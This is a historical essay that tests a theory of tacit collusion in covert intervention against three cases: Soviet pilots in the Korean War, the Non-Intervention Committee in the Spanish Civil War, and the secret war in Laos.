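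According to the July estimate, Soviet leaders almost certainly believed they could send more pilots to North Korea and Manchuria "under methods presently employed" without serious risk of a wider war. They probably did not believe they could send Soviet-manned planes over UN-held territory without a grave risk of global war. American analysts had read the limits on Soviet flights as a sign of restraint, much as Carson's theory predicts. But they inferred this restraint from where the pilots flew and how they operated, and did not mention Moscow's public denials.

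### The decision to say nothing

The American government turned down at least one plan that might have given the secret away. In January 1953, in the last days of Truman's presidency, the Psychological Strategy Board, which planned propaganda, asked to use Russian broadcasts and leaflets to encourage desertion. Lineer reports that officials refused because people could have inferred that Americans were fighting Soviet forces. Lineer gives a source for the request but not for the reason it was refused. That gap matters because this episode is the closest thing to a recorded debate under Truman.

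The objection no longer held by April 1953, when the UN Command, under Eisenhower, offered a cash reward to any MiG pilot who defected. Zaloga writes that the Command broadcast the offer in Russian and that B-29s dropped leaflets on several Soviet regiments. The offer implied that Russians were flying the MiGs without requiring anyone in Washington to say so.

The official silence otherwise continued. In May 1953 returning American prisoners told officials they had seen uniformed Soviets flying MiGs. One had lived a few hundred yards from an airfield and watched them take off every day. The government classified these accounts. In November, after the armistice, a working group on prisoners recorded that there should be "no unfavorable publicity concerning Soviet participation". These papers show that officials kept silent on purpose, but not why. Lineer also uses papers from November 1953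 as evidence that Truman had chosen to conceal the Soviet role, although Truman had left office ten months earlier.

Lineer's account of Truman's reasoning is guesswork. Lineer supposes that Truman could have disclosed the Soviet role, done nothing, or actively hidden it, and that disclosure would have brought public pressure for a declaration of war, as happened before the war with Spain in 1898. This is plausible, but Lineer cites no meeting at which Truman weighed these choices.

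The most direct evidence of motive comes from Paul Nitze, who headed policy planning at the State Department in the early 1950s. Korean War Educator quotes Nitze as saying that if officials had started to disclose the facts, "the American public would demand retaliation", and that they did not want war with the Soviet Union. Nitze was in a position to know, and his explanation nearly matches Carson's argument about hawks. But he gave it in hindsight, and the website does not say when or to whom. Weathersby also told American RadioWorks that Truman kept the secret to prevent a domestic outcry, but that is a historian's interpretation rather than a second firsthand account.

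Truman had personal reasons to hide the fact that Soviet pilots were killing Americans with impunity, since Republicans had accused him of inviting the invasion of South Korea. But Eisenhower, who had campaigned against Truman's handling of the war and could have blamed him for the concealment, also kept the secret. This suggests that protecting Truman's reputation was not the only reason for the secrecy.

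American officials were also selective about what they hid. According to Lineer, the Truman administration accused the Soviet Union of everything except fighting. In December 1953 the American ambassador to the UN, Henry Cabot Lodge Jr., charged that Soviet officers had run the camps in which thousands of prisoners died, but did not mention Soviet combat forces. An official commenting on a draft speech for the debate noted that the Americans were holding back their figures on Soviet troops "for rebuttal purposes". They were apparently willing to use the figures if the debate went badly, so their silence was as much tactical as principled.

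This selectiveness could also reflect a wish to protect intelligence sources. The government learned about some of the Soviet advisers from a captured North Korean major, but much of its evidence about the pilots came from radio intercepts. It had strong reasons to keep those intercepts secret, as it did after a naval air fight on 18 November 1952. By mid-1953, however, it also had eyewitness accounts from returned prisoners, which it could have published without revealing that it was listening to Soviet radio. Source protection therefore explains the silence better in 1951 than at the end of the war.

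In May 1953, the National Security Council discussed whether to extend the war beyond Korea. Lineer quotes a warning in the minutes that this would bring "a probable Soviet intervention" and a real possibility of general war. Soviet pilots had by then been fighting Americans for two and a half years, but the officials evidently did not count that as intervention, or at least not as the kind they feared. This supports Carson's idea that both sides could break a limit and still treat it as intact.

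Fear of escalation explains less of the secrecy after the armistice. When the American ambassador to South Korea later urged the government to reveal the Soviet role, few supported the idea. By then, Lineer writes, political passion over Korea had gone and provoking the Soviets served no useful purpose. Officials had probably kept the secret at first to contain the war, but they seem to have continued partly because they saw little to gain by revealing it.

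Evidence of motive from the time is better on the Soviet side. Stalin's order on captured pilots and his withdrawal of Soviet advisers from the front before the invasion both show him trying to avoid exposure. Weathersby thinks Stalin's main concern in the summer of 1950 was to avoid a military confrontation with the United States. But he did not want the war to end quickly. In June 1951 he told Mao that a drawn-out war would teach the Chinese army modern warfare and damage American prestige. Secrecy allowed him to prolong the war while limiting the danger to the Soviet Union.

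### A Chinese army and a strafed airfield

China's intervention in the same war was too big to hide, even though its soldiers were called volunteers. By October 1950 UN forces had overrun much of North Korea, and Reiter argues in the H-Diplo roundtable that a force small enough to stay covert could not have driven them out. An estimate published by the U.S. State Department put the number of Chinese soldiers in Korea at 277,000 in July 1951 and 680,000 a year later. UN troops also took prisoners, and by the summer of 1952 the return of prisoners was the only issue still holding up an armistice.

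China's open intervention does not fit Carson's theory well. American hawks could see that China was killing many Americans, yet Truman kept the ground war inside Korea and did not bomb China. So public knowledge of an enemy's intervention does not always force leaders to escalate. Carson could reply that war with the nuclear-armed Soviet Union would have been much worse than war with China. In the terms of the worked example, L was larger, so even a small increase in the chance of war could justify silence. That is reasonable, but it means the size of the possible war mattered at least as much as pressure from hawks.

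The other open act was a mistake. On 8 October 1950, before any Soviet pilot had fought over Korea, two American F-80 jets strafed a Soviet airfield near Sukhaya Rechka, about 60 miles north of the Korean border, and did considerable damage to parked aircraft. The Soviet government protested, and the United States admitted the attack and expressed regret. Korean War Educator attributes the attack to a navigational error and says the Air Force punished the pilots. The Soviet Union did not retaliate openly, and American intelligence took the apparent lack of reaction as a sign that the Soviets would stay out of the war.

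A complaint and an excuse were enough to settle the matter, as in Goffman's account of a blunder. Acknowledging the incident eased tensions because the Americans could truthfully say it was unintentional, an excuse nobody could have made for the Soviet air campaign.

Secrecy also depended on where the evidence was. The damaged planes at Sukhaya Rechka were on Soviet soil, so Moscow could have proved the attack if Washington had denied it. In the air war over North Korea, most of the Soviet wreckage and bodies fell on communist-held ground. The Soviet Union could keep its pilots away from UN-held territory because they were defending supply lines in the north. Chinese soldiers had to fight wherever the front was, so UN forces could capture them or find their bodies.

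It is hard to tell how much secrecy itself helped contain the war, because the rule that kept Soviet pilots away from UN-held ground both prevented their capture and kept them from bombing American troops and airfields. American analysts thought Soviet leaders probably saw a grave risk of global war in sending planes there. If that risk was real, the geographical limit may have done more than the silence to prevent escalation.

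### What leaked, and how the story came out

The secret was leaking by 1951. According to Korean War Educator, an American reporter confirmed the presence of Soviet pilots that year and a general admitted it, while both governments kept denying it in public. American airmen called the best enemy pilots "honchos", from a Japanese word for a squad leader, and some reported seeing blond men eject from damaged MiGs. Walker Mahurin, who commanded a group of Sabre fighters, later wrote that "we were fighting the Russian air force".

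None of this led the public to demand war. Keeping quiet after such leaks makes sense if an unconfirmed report is much less dangerous than an official statement, as the revised formula allows. Truman was franker in private, writing in an April 1954 memo, "In Korea, we whipped the Russian air force."

The silence also misled historians. Lineer argues that scholars could play down the Soviet part in the war because neither government had published much to contradict them. The Soviet side began to talk first. On 25 June 1989 the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* described the air war in some detail in reply to a reader who had asked whether Soviet troops helped to defend North Korea. Lobov's articles followed from October 1990. In June 1994 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, gave South Korea's president a collection of high-level documents on the war, and Russia's Presidential Archive later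 released about 1,200 pages of such papers. Winter-Levy places the main American declassification about half a century after the war.

The families of Soviet airmen lived with the secrecy for decades. The authorities told the Russian public that the men had died on a "special mission" or of "strange diseases", and buried them in a remote cemetery at Port Arthur, then a Soviet enclave in Manchuria. American families knew that their relatives had disappeared in a war, but official silence hid from them that the enemy had often been the Soviet Union, and that it might have records of their relatives' fate.

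The search for the missing on both sides helped make the air war public. In September 1998 a joint American and Russian commission on prisoners and missing servicemen brought five American pilots and six Russian representatives together in Virginia to help find the remains of 45 Soviet pilots. One of the Americans, the former Sabre pilot William Brown, had spent 34 years in the Air Force preparing to fight the Soviets, and he said it was eerie to sit across the table from them.

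## A shared official pretence: the Non-Intervention Committee in Spain

In Korea, two governments kept a secret by saying as little as possible, but during the Spanish Civil War the European powers kept up a pretence of non-intervention through official meetings. For more than two years, diplomats on the Non-Intervention Committee in London administered a ban on intervention that several of their own governments were breaking.

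The Spanish Civil War began in July 1936, when a group of generals rebelled against the Republic's elected government. Germany and Italy quickly sent help to the rebels, known as the Nationalists, who were soon led by General Francisco Franco. France supplied the Republic, but in early August it proposed that all foreign powers stay out, and Britain agreed. When the French ambassador took the plan to the German foreign minister, the two discussed the fact that France was already arming one side and Germany the other. Five days later, Germany told Britain that it had sent no war materials and would send none.

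Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union all accepted the plan that month. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Non-Intervention Committee* notes that the agreement was never a signed treaty. Each government did make an explicit promise, but they tacitly accepted that one of them could break its promise without the others declaring the agreement dead.

A public body can keep up a fiction like this if its rules separate what the members know from what they have officially established. The body treats evidence such as a captured soldier or a press report as an allegation, the accused government denies it, and the question stays open. The fiction can continue as long as the other members keep attending, even if they do not believe the denial.

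### How the committee worked

The committee first met in London on 9 September 1936. Twenty-seven European states joined. Switzerland stayed out because of its neutrality, and neither side in Spain had a seat. A smaller group, including Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union, did the daily work. The Earl of Plymouth, a British Conservative who soon became chairman, often adjourned meetings when it suited the Germans and Italians.

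Only a member government could bring a complaint to the committee, so the Republic, which was not a member, needed one to take up its evidence. The chairman passed each complaint to the accused government and asked for an explanation. The committee could not punish anyone if the explanation was false.

The Germans did not expect much from the committee. Otto von Bismarck, a diplomat and grandson of the chancellor, reported that its founders were less interested in immediate action than in "pacifying the aroused feelings of the Leftist parties". Joachim von Ribbentrop, who represented Germany on the committee, wrote in his memoirs that "Intervention Committee" would have been a better name, because the members spent their time explaining or concealing what their countries were doing in Spain.

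In April 1937 the committee began posting observers at ports and borders, while warships from Britain, France, Germany and Italy patrolled the coast. The observers could report a banned cargo but not seize it. Nobody watched the air routes, and about 42 ships escaped inspection by the end of July. The scheme cost £898,000, of which each of the five main powers paid 16%. Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union, whose weapons shipments the scheme was meant to detect, therefore paid almost half.

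### What the members sent, and what they knew

Germany sent about 16,000 men in all, with around 10,000 in Spain at any one time, according to the London Review of Books (2015). It also sent 732 combat aircraft and 110 training aircraft. Many of the men served in the Condor Legion, a force of mainly bombers and fighters. Italy sent far more soldiers, over 70,000 by most estimates. According to Correll's *The Condor Legion* (2013), the Soviet Union sent only two or three thousand people but the most aircraft, about 1,000 compared with at least 600 from Italy.

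Much of this was an open secret. Evening Post's *Hitler's Dilemma* (1937), a New Zealand newspaper article of 2 January, put the German force at 6,000 to 10,000, which was about right. Its estimate of considerably fewer Italians was soon badly out of date. An Irish diplomatic report reproduced in Documents on Irish Foreign Policy noted that the German government had not formally denied the stories and concluded that they were more or less correct.

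By December 1936 Britain and France had clear evidence of at least 5,000 German soldiers in Spain. In November the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, had told the House of Commons that other governments were more to blame for breaches of non-intervention than Germany and Italy. He meant the Soviet Union but did not name it. France secretly went on supplying the Republic with weapons and planes while playing an active part in the committee, according to the Virtual Museum of the Spanish Civil War.

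### Italian soldiers at Guadalajara

The pretence was hardest to maintain in March 1937, when about 35,000 Italians attacked near Guadalajara, north-east of Madrid. Most belonged to Fascist militia units, but one division came from the regular army. The Republic's forces, which included Italian anti-fascists of the International Brigades, stopped the attack and drove the attackers back. They captured several hundred soldiers and many orders and letters.

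The Republic published the captured papers and took its case to the League of Nations. In the committee, the Soviet representative, Ivan Maisky, accused Italy of having 60,000 men in Spain. In January the Germans and Italians had spoken as if their men were genuine volunteers. The Italian representative, Dino Grandi, still called the Italians volunteers but said he hoped none would leave until the war was over.

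The label still helped Italy because "volunteer" had no settled legal meaning. Rinaldi (2024), in *The Spanish Civil War and the Legacy of Nineteenth-Century Adventurers*, shows that people looking for a legal status for the foreigners in Spain struggled to get away from the image of the roving adventurer, who could be a hero or an opportunist. That image did not fit a division of the Italian army well.

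Italy assured the other members that it would not break up non-intervention, and the patrols started the next month as planned. By June Italy had largely stopped hiding its operations, although Germans could still go to prison for mentioning Germany's.

The exposure did not produce a demand for war in Britain or France, which counts against Carson's claim about hawks. It may have had more effect in Italy. Grandi's outburst suggests that Mussolini found it harder to withdraw after a public defeat than he would have after a secret one. In that sense exposure did make the war harder to limit, but it did so by hurting the Italian government's pride.

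### Submarines without a country

In August 1937 Italian submarines began attacking merchant ships in the Mediterranean to cut off the Republic's supplies. They did not identify themselves, and Italy was not officially at war. At the end of the month one of them fired a torpedo at a British destroyer, the *Havock*, and missed. The Admiralty knew the submarines were Italian because British codebreakers could read Italian naval signals, but explaining how it knew would have exposed the codebreaking.

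Britain and France called a conference at Nyon, Switzerland. Before it opened, the Soviet Union publicly accused Italy of sinking two of its ships. Italy and Germany stayed away and argued that the Non-Intervention Committee should deal with the matter.

Nine states, including the Soviet Union, signed the Nyon Agreement on 14 September 1937. The text says that submarines had repeatedly attacked merchant ships and that these attacks should be treated as "acts of piracy", but it does not say whose submarines they were (lagen.nu, *Nyon Agreement, 1937*, 1937). Any submarine that unlawfully attacked a non-Spanish merchant ship was to be "counter-attacked and, if possible, destroyed". Three days later, the signatories extended the measures to cover attacks by surface ships and aircraft (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, *Agreement supplementary to The Nyon Agreement*, 1937).

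Piracy normally means private robbery at sea, so it was an odd word for attacks by a navy's submarines. But it let Britain and France threaten force without accusing Italy of an act of war. It also meant that Mussolini could not protest at the sinking of a submarine without admitting that it was Italian.

The signatories left room for Italy to join by setting aside the Tyrrhenian Sea, off Italy's west coast, for possible "special arrangements". Papers Past's *Nyon Agreement*, a news report from 13 September, said that Britain and France would supply at least 60 destroyers and invite Italy to share the patrol. Italy refused the next day because the plan did not give it full equality with the other powers, as the Hokitika Guardian's *Nyon Agreement* (1937) reported. On 30 September Italy, the state responsible for the piracy, joined the patrol by signing a supplementary agreement with Britain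 and France in Paris, which BAILII lists as *Agreement Piracy in the Mediterranean (Supplementary to the Nyon Arrangement)* (1937).

The attacks fell off sharply. The threat of force probably helped, although Italy seems to have called off its submarines in early September, before the delegates met. The New Zealand newspaper Press argued in *Measures Against Piracy* (1937) that Britain and France had disregarded German and Italian wishes over Spain for the first time since the war began.

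The Nyon conference is the best example in the Spanish war of silence used to limit a conflict. Britain and France could oppose the submarine attacks without naming Italy as the culprit because Italy had denied them from the start. *Against Piracy* (Otago Daily Times, 1937) reports that the French foreign minister, Yvon Delbos, still worried that Mussolini would respond by sending Franco more help. It also notes that leaving the culprit unnamed allowed the Nationalists to claim they had proof that at least two of the submarines were Russian.

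### Why Germany held back

Carson's main archival finding about Spain, as Winter-Levy reports it, is that Nazi Germany tracked the Soviet Union's covert involvement and carefully adjusted its own to avoid emboldening hawks in France and Britain. This fits Carson's theory very well, since it shows a dictatorship worrying about public opinion in foreign democracies.

Other evidence points to restraint. According to the London Review of Books article, Hitler feared that the war would spread and tried to limit Germany's share by encouraging Italy to do more. In the winter of 1936, Time reported a rumour that Franco wanted another 60,000 German soldiers. Hitler never sent anywhere near that many. He and his generals thought that Germany would not be ready for a major war until 1940, according to the University of Nevada, Reno.

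German secrecy had limits from the start. According to HistoryNet, orders in August 1936 barred six German fighter pilots from combat, except to escort transport planes, because their mission was secret. They handed their aircraft to Spanish pilots, who soon crashed three of the six. The German authorities then let their own men fly.

Germany was also willing to use force openly. In May 1937, after Republican aircraft bombed the German warship *Deutschland*, a German squadron shelled the port of Almería and killed about 20 civilians. Germany and Italy withdrew from the patrols but returned in June. The shelling did not start a wider war, perhaps because Germany could present it as a single reprisal. Publicly admitting that the Condor Legion was fighting for Franco would have committed Germany to much more.

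Germany dropped the secrecy once Franco had won. The Virtual Museum of the Spanish Civil War's *Celebrating the Condor Legion* describes a week of parades and speeches in 1939 for the returning men. By then publicity could no longer widen the war in Spain, but Hitler had also occupied Prague and had less reason to care what the British and French thought.

Hitler was trying to keep Germany out of a large war until it was ready, not to limit the war for its own sake. This was a much narrower aim than the shared interest in peace that Carson's account suggests. In November 1937 he told his commanders that a complete victory for Franco was undesirable, because a longer war would keep up tension in the Mediterranean. He also considered how Germany might profit if Italy ended up fighting France and Britain.

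### Escalation control or appeasement

Many historians describe non-intervention as appeasement, an attempt by Britain and France to avoid war by giving way to the dictators. The Virtual Museum of the Spanish Civil War's *International Context* calls the agreement a charade from the outset and part of a policy to avoid a new war with Germany. *Appeasement Debased* (2020) argues that Britain kept pressing other states to stay committed to non-intervention despite flagrant violations.

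This is closer to Carson's view than it sounds, because an appeaser also wants to prevent a war. But in tacit collusion, each rival restrains itself and gains from the other's silence, while in appeasement one side gives up more. By that test, British policy looks like appeasement. Britain threatened to leave France to face Germany alone if it went on arming the Republic. Papers Past's *Foreign Activities in Spain* reports that in December 1936 London and Paris were about to ask Hitler what Germany needed economically and to offer conditional aid. Neville Chamberlain, who became prime minister in May 1937, made friendship with Mussolini a priority.

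Other historians put more weight on British hostility to communism. An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that the British government at times encouraged the advance of fascism. Eden did say privately that he wanted Franco to win, but his stated reason was that German and Italian involvement would then shrink. The historian Scott Ramsay thinks Britain was hedging so that whichever side won would stay neutral in a later European war.

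Escalation control explains French policy better. The prime minister, Léon Blum, sympathised with the Republic but feared that open support would bring civil war to France as well. Much of the French left wanted to send arms, and Bismarck thought the committee existed partly to calm such people. They were hawks in Carson's sense, though most wanted to help the Republic rather than fight Germany. France and Germany also come closest to sharing a secret, since each was supplying a side and knew that the other was too.

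There was less pressure to contain in Britain, where the Labour Party supported non-intervention in 1936 and rejected it only in October 1937. This supports part of Preble's criticism, in *Covert Wars, To What End?* (2019), that Carson overestimates how hawkish ordinary people are. Preble also argues that Spain was peripheral to the intervening powers, whose survival did not depend on the result. That helps explain why Germany and the Soviet Union could accept limits, but it is harder to reconcile with Italy's deployment of 70,000 men. *Italian Intervention in the Spanish Civil War* (Coverdale, 1976) found that traditional foreign policy mattered more to Mussolini than ideology. In November 1936 Italy secretly obtained a promise of bases in Spain in case of a conflict with France, according to Spartacus Educational's *France and the Spanish Civil War*.

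The Soviet Union fits the theory worst. In October 1936 it accused Germany, Italy and Portugal of breaking the agreement, and later that month it declared itself no more bound by it than the others were. Under Carson's definitions, both this and Maisky's charges after Guadalajara count as exposure. Yet the Soviet Union stayed on the committee and hid its own aid. It wanted France and Britain as allies against Germany, and open intervention would have made that harder. Shulsky's review of Carson mentions a related motive that the book neglects: a government may hide an intervention because it contradicts the peaceful image in its own propaganda.

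### Who paid for the pretence

Non-intervention harmed the Spanish Republic most. As the recognised government, it would normally have been free to buy weapons, but the agreement subjected it to the same arms embargo as the rebels. *An international war raging on Spanish soil* (International Brigade Memorial Trust, 2021) recounts how its foreign minister, Julio Álvarez del Vayo, appealed to the League of Nations for military aid in December 1936. The League endorsed non-intervention and left Spain to the committee. A month later the United States Congress banned arms exports to Spain with only one vote against. The ban did not cover oil, and companies such as Texaco and Shell sold the Nationalists 3.5 million tons on credit, more than twice what the Republic imported.

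Even the Nyon agreement did not protect Spanish merchant ships, according to Papers Past's *British and French Plan Approved By Nyon Conference*. Other ships were not safe either, and between April and June 1938 attacks on British shipping in Spanish waters killed 21 British seamen and several of the committee's observers. That September the Republic announced that it would send the International Brigades home, but Italian troops fought on until Franco won.

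## Both sides breaking the same treaty: Laos and Vietnam

North Vietnam and the United States both broke a treaty they had signed on Laos. North Vietnam kept thousands of soldiers in Laos after promising to leave, and the United States secretly bombed them. Each knew what the other was doing, and both insisted that they respected Laotian neutrality.

Mutual violation can last if each side gains by breaking the rule but would lose more if the rule collapsed. Each side then denies its own breaches and continues to call the rule valid. It can still accuse the other side, because doing so invokes the rule and may even strengthen it. Admitting a breach is more dangerous, because a government that does so has to stop or explain why the rule no longer binds it, and the other side can then claim the same freedom.

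### The 1962 Geneva accords

Laos lies between Vietnam and Thailand. By 1961 its royal government, a neutralist faction and the communist Pathet Lao, backed by North Vietnam, were fighting for control of the country. On 23 July 1962, after fourteen months of talks in Geneva, fourteen states signed a declaration and a protocol meant to take Laos out of the Cold War. The signatories promised to respect its neutrality, to keep it out of military alliances and not to use its territory to interfere in other countries. Foreign troops and military advisers had to leave, and no new ones could enter, although the government could still import weapons for defence. An International Control Commission of Canadians, Indians and Poles supervised the withdrawal. Britain and the Soviet Union, the co-chairs of the conference, had special responsibility for ensuring that the signatories complied.

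The 666 Americans who had been helping the Laotian government left under the commission's observation. Only 40 North Vietnamese passed through its checkpoints, and over 6,000 stayed, according to a statement by President Richard Nixon in the American Presidency Project archive. Nixon was defending American policy when he gave these figures, but the protocol would have been broken even if far fewer North Vietnamese had stayed.

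A coalition government took office under Prince Souvanna Phouma, a neutralist whose half-brother, Prince Souphanouvong, led the Pathet Lao. In April 1963 the Pathet Lao ministers left the capital, Vientiane. Fighting soon resumed, but nobody renounced the accords. Country Studies' *The Secret War*, from the US Library of Congress, calls their continued validity a "diplomatic fiction" in which Souvanna acquiesced.

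The fiction suited both sides. According to *The Unraveling of the 1962 Geneva Accord*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told President Kennedy that a neutral Laos could be kept from becoming a base for communist action against its neighbours. The alternative was probably an American ground war. When the American ambassador Leonard Unger asked for troops in May 1964, the US Army's staff objected that sending them would likely provoke North Vietnam and China to respond, as in Korea. North Vietnam was moving soldiers and supplies through eastern Laos into South Vietnam along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, which an American army in Laos could have blocked.

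### Two hidden wars

Nixon put the number of North Vietnamese troops in Laos at 33,000 in mid-1967, 46,000 a year later and 67,000 in March 1970. These were regular army units and by then made up most of the communist force. More than half a million others had moved down the Ho Chi Minh Trail since 1964. A newspaper report from Vientiane in the CIA's files suggested that Nixon's estimates were too high.

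On the American side, the CIA supplied and paid General Vang Pao's army of Hmong, a people of the northern mountains. Country Studies reports that the operation never involved more than 225 CIA personnel, about fifty of them case officers, and that the agency ran its supplies from Udon Thani in Thailand. Civilian companies chartered by Souvanna's government flew in supplies. American military pilots in civilian clothes guided air strikes, and the Defense Department removed their names from its rosters.

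The bombing began after communist forces nearly drove the neutralist army off the Plain of Jars, a plateau in the north, in May 1964. Wolfson-Ford's *Sibling Rivalry* (2023) describes a dinner on 19 May at which Souvanna asked Unger why the United States did not bomb North Vietnam and China. Souvanna's government authorised American air operations on 21 May. Wolfson-Ford dates the bombing from that day, but the US Air Force's official history, Anthony and Sexton's *The War in Northern Laos* (1993), describes only photographic flights before 25 May. On 25 May, pilots from Air America, an airline the CIA secretly owned, flew ten missions in the Laotian air force's propeller planes.

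Unger went to the airport, saw bullet holes in several of the planes and stopped using the American pilots. He feared that the press, the commission and other embassies would find out. In early June, Thai pilots flew some of the strikes instead. President Johnson went much further on 1 December, when he authorised the US Air Force and Navy to attack targets of opportunity along the roads of Laos. The campaign, called Barrel Roll, began in the south on 14 December and reached the north a week later. It peaked in 1969, when American airmen flew 300 strike missions a day over northern Laos, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Barrel Roll*.

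The Americans designed the chain of command for their missions in Laos to look compatible with the accords they were breaking. The National Security Council in Washington approved the early missions. Orders went to the Pacific commander and then to the 2d Air Division in South Vietnam, which planned the Air Force's flights. But the ambassador in Vientiane had the final say, because the accords ruled out American bases or a military advisory group in Laos. New programmes and targets also needed the Laotian government's approval. William Sullivan, who succeeded Unger as ambassador in December 1964, reminded Washington that it might have to give up military opportunities for the sake of Laotian politics.

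Washington also hoped the early raids would send Hanoi a message, and it insisted on at least 48 hours between missions so that each would stand out. Hanoi knew exactly who was bombing it, but in early January 1965 American officials in the region concluded that the raids had done little to discourage it, and they wanted a heavier effort. On 13 January, sixteen fighter-bombers destroyed the Ban Ken bridge in northern Laos, while eight other jets attacked the guns defending it. Anthony and Sexton note that planners hoped the larger force would help Hanoi get the message.

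### Why officials would not admit the bombing

Souvanna wanted secrecy more than the Americans did. In June 1964, he agreed to let American fighters escort the reconnaissance flights but insisted that Washington not announce it. He recommended the communists' own tactics of denial and, if necessary, lying. When Sullivan suggested more candour in December, Souvanna refused, saying "we should let the action speak for us". Sullivan later complained of having to behave like the North Vietnamese ambassador and "deny it all".

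Wolfson-Ford thinks Souvanna partly wanted to protect his reputation as a neutralist, which he and Souphanouvong both claimed to be. Three days after authorising the American flights, Souvanna drafted a letter to Britain and the Soviet Union calling himself a man "whose neutralist sentiments cannot be suspected". Sullivan believed that the Soviet Union would support Souvanna only as long as he kept up his public posture. If he admitted the bombing, the Soviets would denounce him and might break off relations, and North Vietnam might invade with its full strength.

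Sullivan feared that an admission would force Moscow and Hanoi to react to something they already knew about. This is a fear of escalation, but it does not depend on American hawks. Goffman's account of the challenge that follows an open offence describes it better than Carson's account of domestic pressure does.

The Americans also had their own reason for secrecy. In November 1965, photographs showed that the North Vietnamese were hiding a new supply road under trellises. Souvanna recommended spraying defoliants to expose it. William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, endorsed the idea in a memo to the acting secretary, *Action Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs* (Bundy, 1965). He wrote that the US government admitted only to reconnaissance flights in Laos because of "Lao sensitivities" and its own position under the Geneva accords. Bundy expected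 the Pathet Lao, Hanoi and Beijing to publicise the spraying as proof of American escalation, and planned to respond with the same silence. The acting secretary approved the plan four days later.

Bundy evidently thought that enemy accusations would do less harm than American confirmation. This supports Carson's view that acknowledgement matters even when the facts are circulating. However, Bundy does not mention pressure to widen the war in the memo, and an admission would also have been legally embarrassing.

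Other officials worried about being caught in a lie. After the Air America flights, Unger intended to tell reporters that no Americans had taken part. The State Department advised against a flat denial in case the truth came out. It proposed that Souvanna say, if necessary, that his government had temporarily hired a few civilian pilots. For Barrel Roll, the National Security Council ordered officials to say nothing unless a plane was lost. If that happened, they were to insist that the planes had merely been escorting reconnaissance flights, according to the order quoted in Time's *Pentagon Papers*.

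On 15 January 1965, two days after the attack on the bridge, Johnson was asked about reports of American bombing. He replied that everyone knew the United States was helping Laos defend itself, and would not go into detail. His answer was closer to an evasion than to a lie, which is what Wolfson-Ford calls it. Johnson could be evasive because he was also making war openly in Vietnam, which protected him from the charge of weakness that Weeks thinks should deter democratic leaders from secrecy.

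### How Moscow behaved

As co-chair, the Soviet Union could have demanded that the signatories meet over either side's violations, but it mostly avoided doing so. During the Geneva talks, Sullivan and his superior, Averell Harriman, had reached an informal understanding with the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Georgi Pushkin. According to Country Studies, as long as the United States did not technically violate the protocol, the Soviet Union would not feel compelled, out of consideration for its ally in Hanoi, to respond to American activities in Laos.

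This makes Laos an awkward example of tacit collusion, because diplomats had discussed the arrangement, although they had presumably not agreed to overlook 300 air strikes a day. The collusion became tacit later, when the war went beyond anything the protocol allowed and Moscow still did not end the arrangement. Sullivan had helped negotiate the understanding and then supervised the bombing that tested it, so he was well placed to understand how much depended on appearances.

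Country Studies argues that American support for Souvanna stayed within the letter of the protocol because the United States had no bases or ground troops in Laos and no alliance with it. This argument is hard to accept in the case of the American military pilots who worked there in civilian clothes, but Soviet diplomats could have used it as a reason not to object if they wanted one.

Moscow was no more willing to restrain its ally. In May 1964 Souvanna complained that the Soviet ambassador had refused to act on his protests about communist attacks. Keefer and Patterson, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964–1968, Volume XXVIII, Laos*, record that later American efforts to reach a new settlement through Soviet good offices also failed. These sources show Soviet conduct only as American and Laotian officials saw it, so they do not establish whether Moscow kept quiet to avoid a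 wider war, to spare Hanoi an inquiry into its own troops, or because it had little influence there.

### What each side accused the other of

The two sides in Laos accused each other constantly, whereas the Americans had kept quiet about Soviet pilots in Korea. Radio Hanoi and Radio Pathet Lao charged that American aid to Souvanna violated the protocol. Souphanouvong made similar charges in private letters to Souvanna, which Wolfson-Ford found in Souvanna's diaries. In July 1964 Souphanouvong wrote that American planes were bombing the population daily and that he had "very certain information" that Souvanna had consented. By December he was reporting hundreds of civilians killed or injured. In March 1965 he wrote that the planes came from South Vietnam, Thailand and the US Seventh Fleet.

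He was right about the bombing and about who had approved it. Yet he told Souvanna in December 1964 that the charge of North Vietnamese intervention had no basis, and in April 1966 that North Vietnam strictly respected Laotian neutrality.

Some of Souphanouvong's other charges seem to have been false when he made them. In July 1964 he accused the Americans of spraying toxic chemicals, but Bundy's memo, sixteen months later, described the proposed use of defoliants as the first in American air operations in Laos. Such charges probably made the true ones easier to ignore.

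The United States was just as ready to expose North Vietnam. The 1964 reconnaissance flights were meant partly to document violations of the accords, and the State Department told reporters about them. It even said that Souvanna and the commission had received the photographs, although Unger had not yet seen any of the Plain of Jars. The pictures that reached him in June disappointed him. They showed communist forces on land the neutralists had held, but the government's photo analysts could not prove that North Vietnamese troops were there.

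Both sides were unwilling to declare the accords dead, but under Carson's definitions neither was colluding to hide the other's presence. Each denied its own violations, so it could treat the other's accusations as propaganda. The commission could not easily settle the matter because the Pathet Lao denied it access. If anyone colluded in the stricter sense, it was Moscow, which kept quiet about what the Americans were doing.

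### How the American part came out

By 1969 American newspapers had reported parts of the secret war. In February Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, announced a new subcommittee to review the country's military commitments abroad. Its chairman, Stuart Symington, describes its origins in *U.S. Commitments Abroad and the Military Procurement Authorization Bill* (Congressional Record, 1970). The subcommittee heard testimony on Laos in closed session on 20–22 October, and a CIA memo shows that the agency's director testified on 28 October.

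The Senate debated Laos openly on 15 December. In the Congressional Record (1969), the majority leader, Mike Mansfield, describes the air strikes on the trail and around the Plain of Jars as "open knowledge". But when Fulbright asked what the defence bill of almost $80 billion would pay for in Laos, Mansfield replied that he did not know the details, even though he sat on the relevant subcommittee. Fulbright also asked whether senators were being asked to fund a programme they were uninformed about.

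Mansfield and John Sherman Cooper proposed limiting American support for local forces in Laos and Thailand to supplies, equipment and training. Congress eventually passed a version that barred American ground combat troops from both countries. Mansfield mainly wanted to prevent another war like the one in Vietnam.

Nixon had already been gradually admitting American involvement in Laos. By January 1970 he had said publicly that American planes were attacking the Ho Chi Minh Trail, flying reconnaissance in northern Laos and engaging in "some other activities". On 6 March he published a longer statement, in which he acknowledged combat missions in support of Laotian forces in the north. He said that 1,040 Americans were working for their government in Laos, directly or on contract, and that 390 of them gave military advice or training. He did not mention the CIA. Four days later, the Washington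 Post published Jack Foisie's report from Vientiane, *AID Mission in Lao Used as CIA Cover* (Foisie, 1970), which described agents posing as civilian aid workers while they trained guerrillas.

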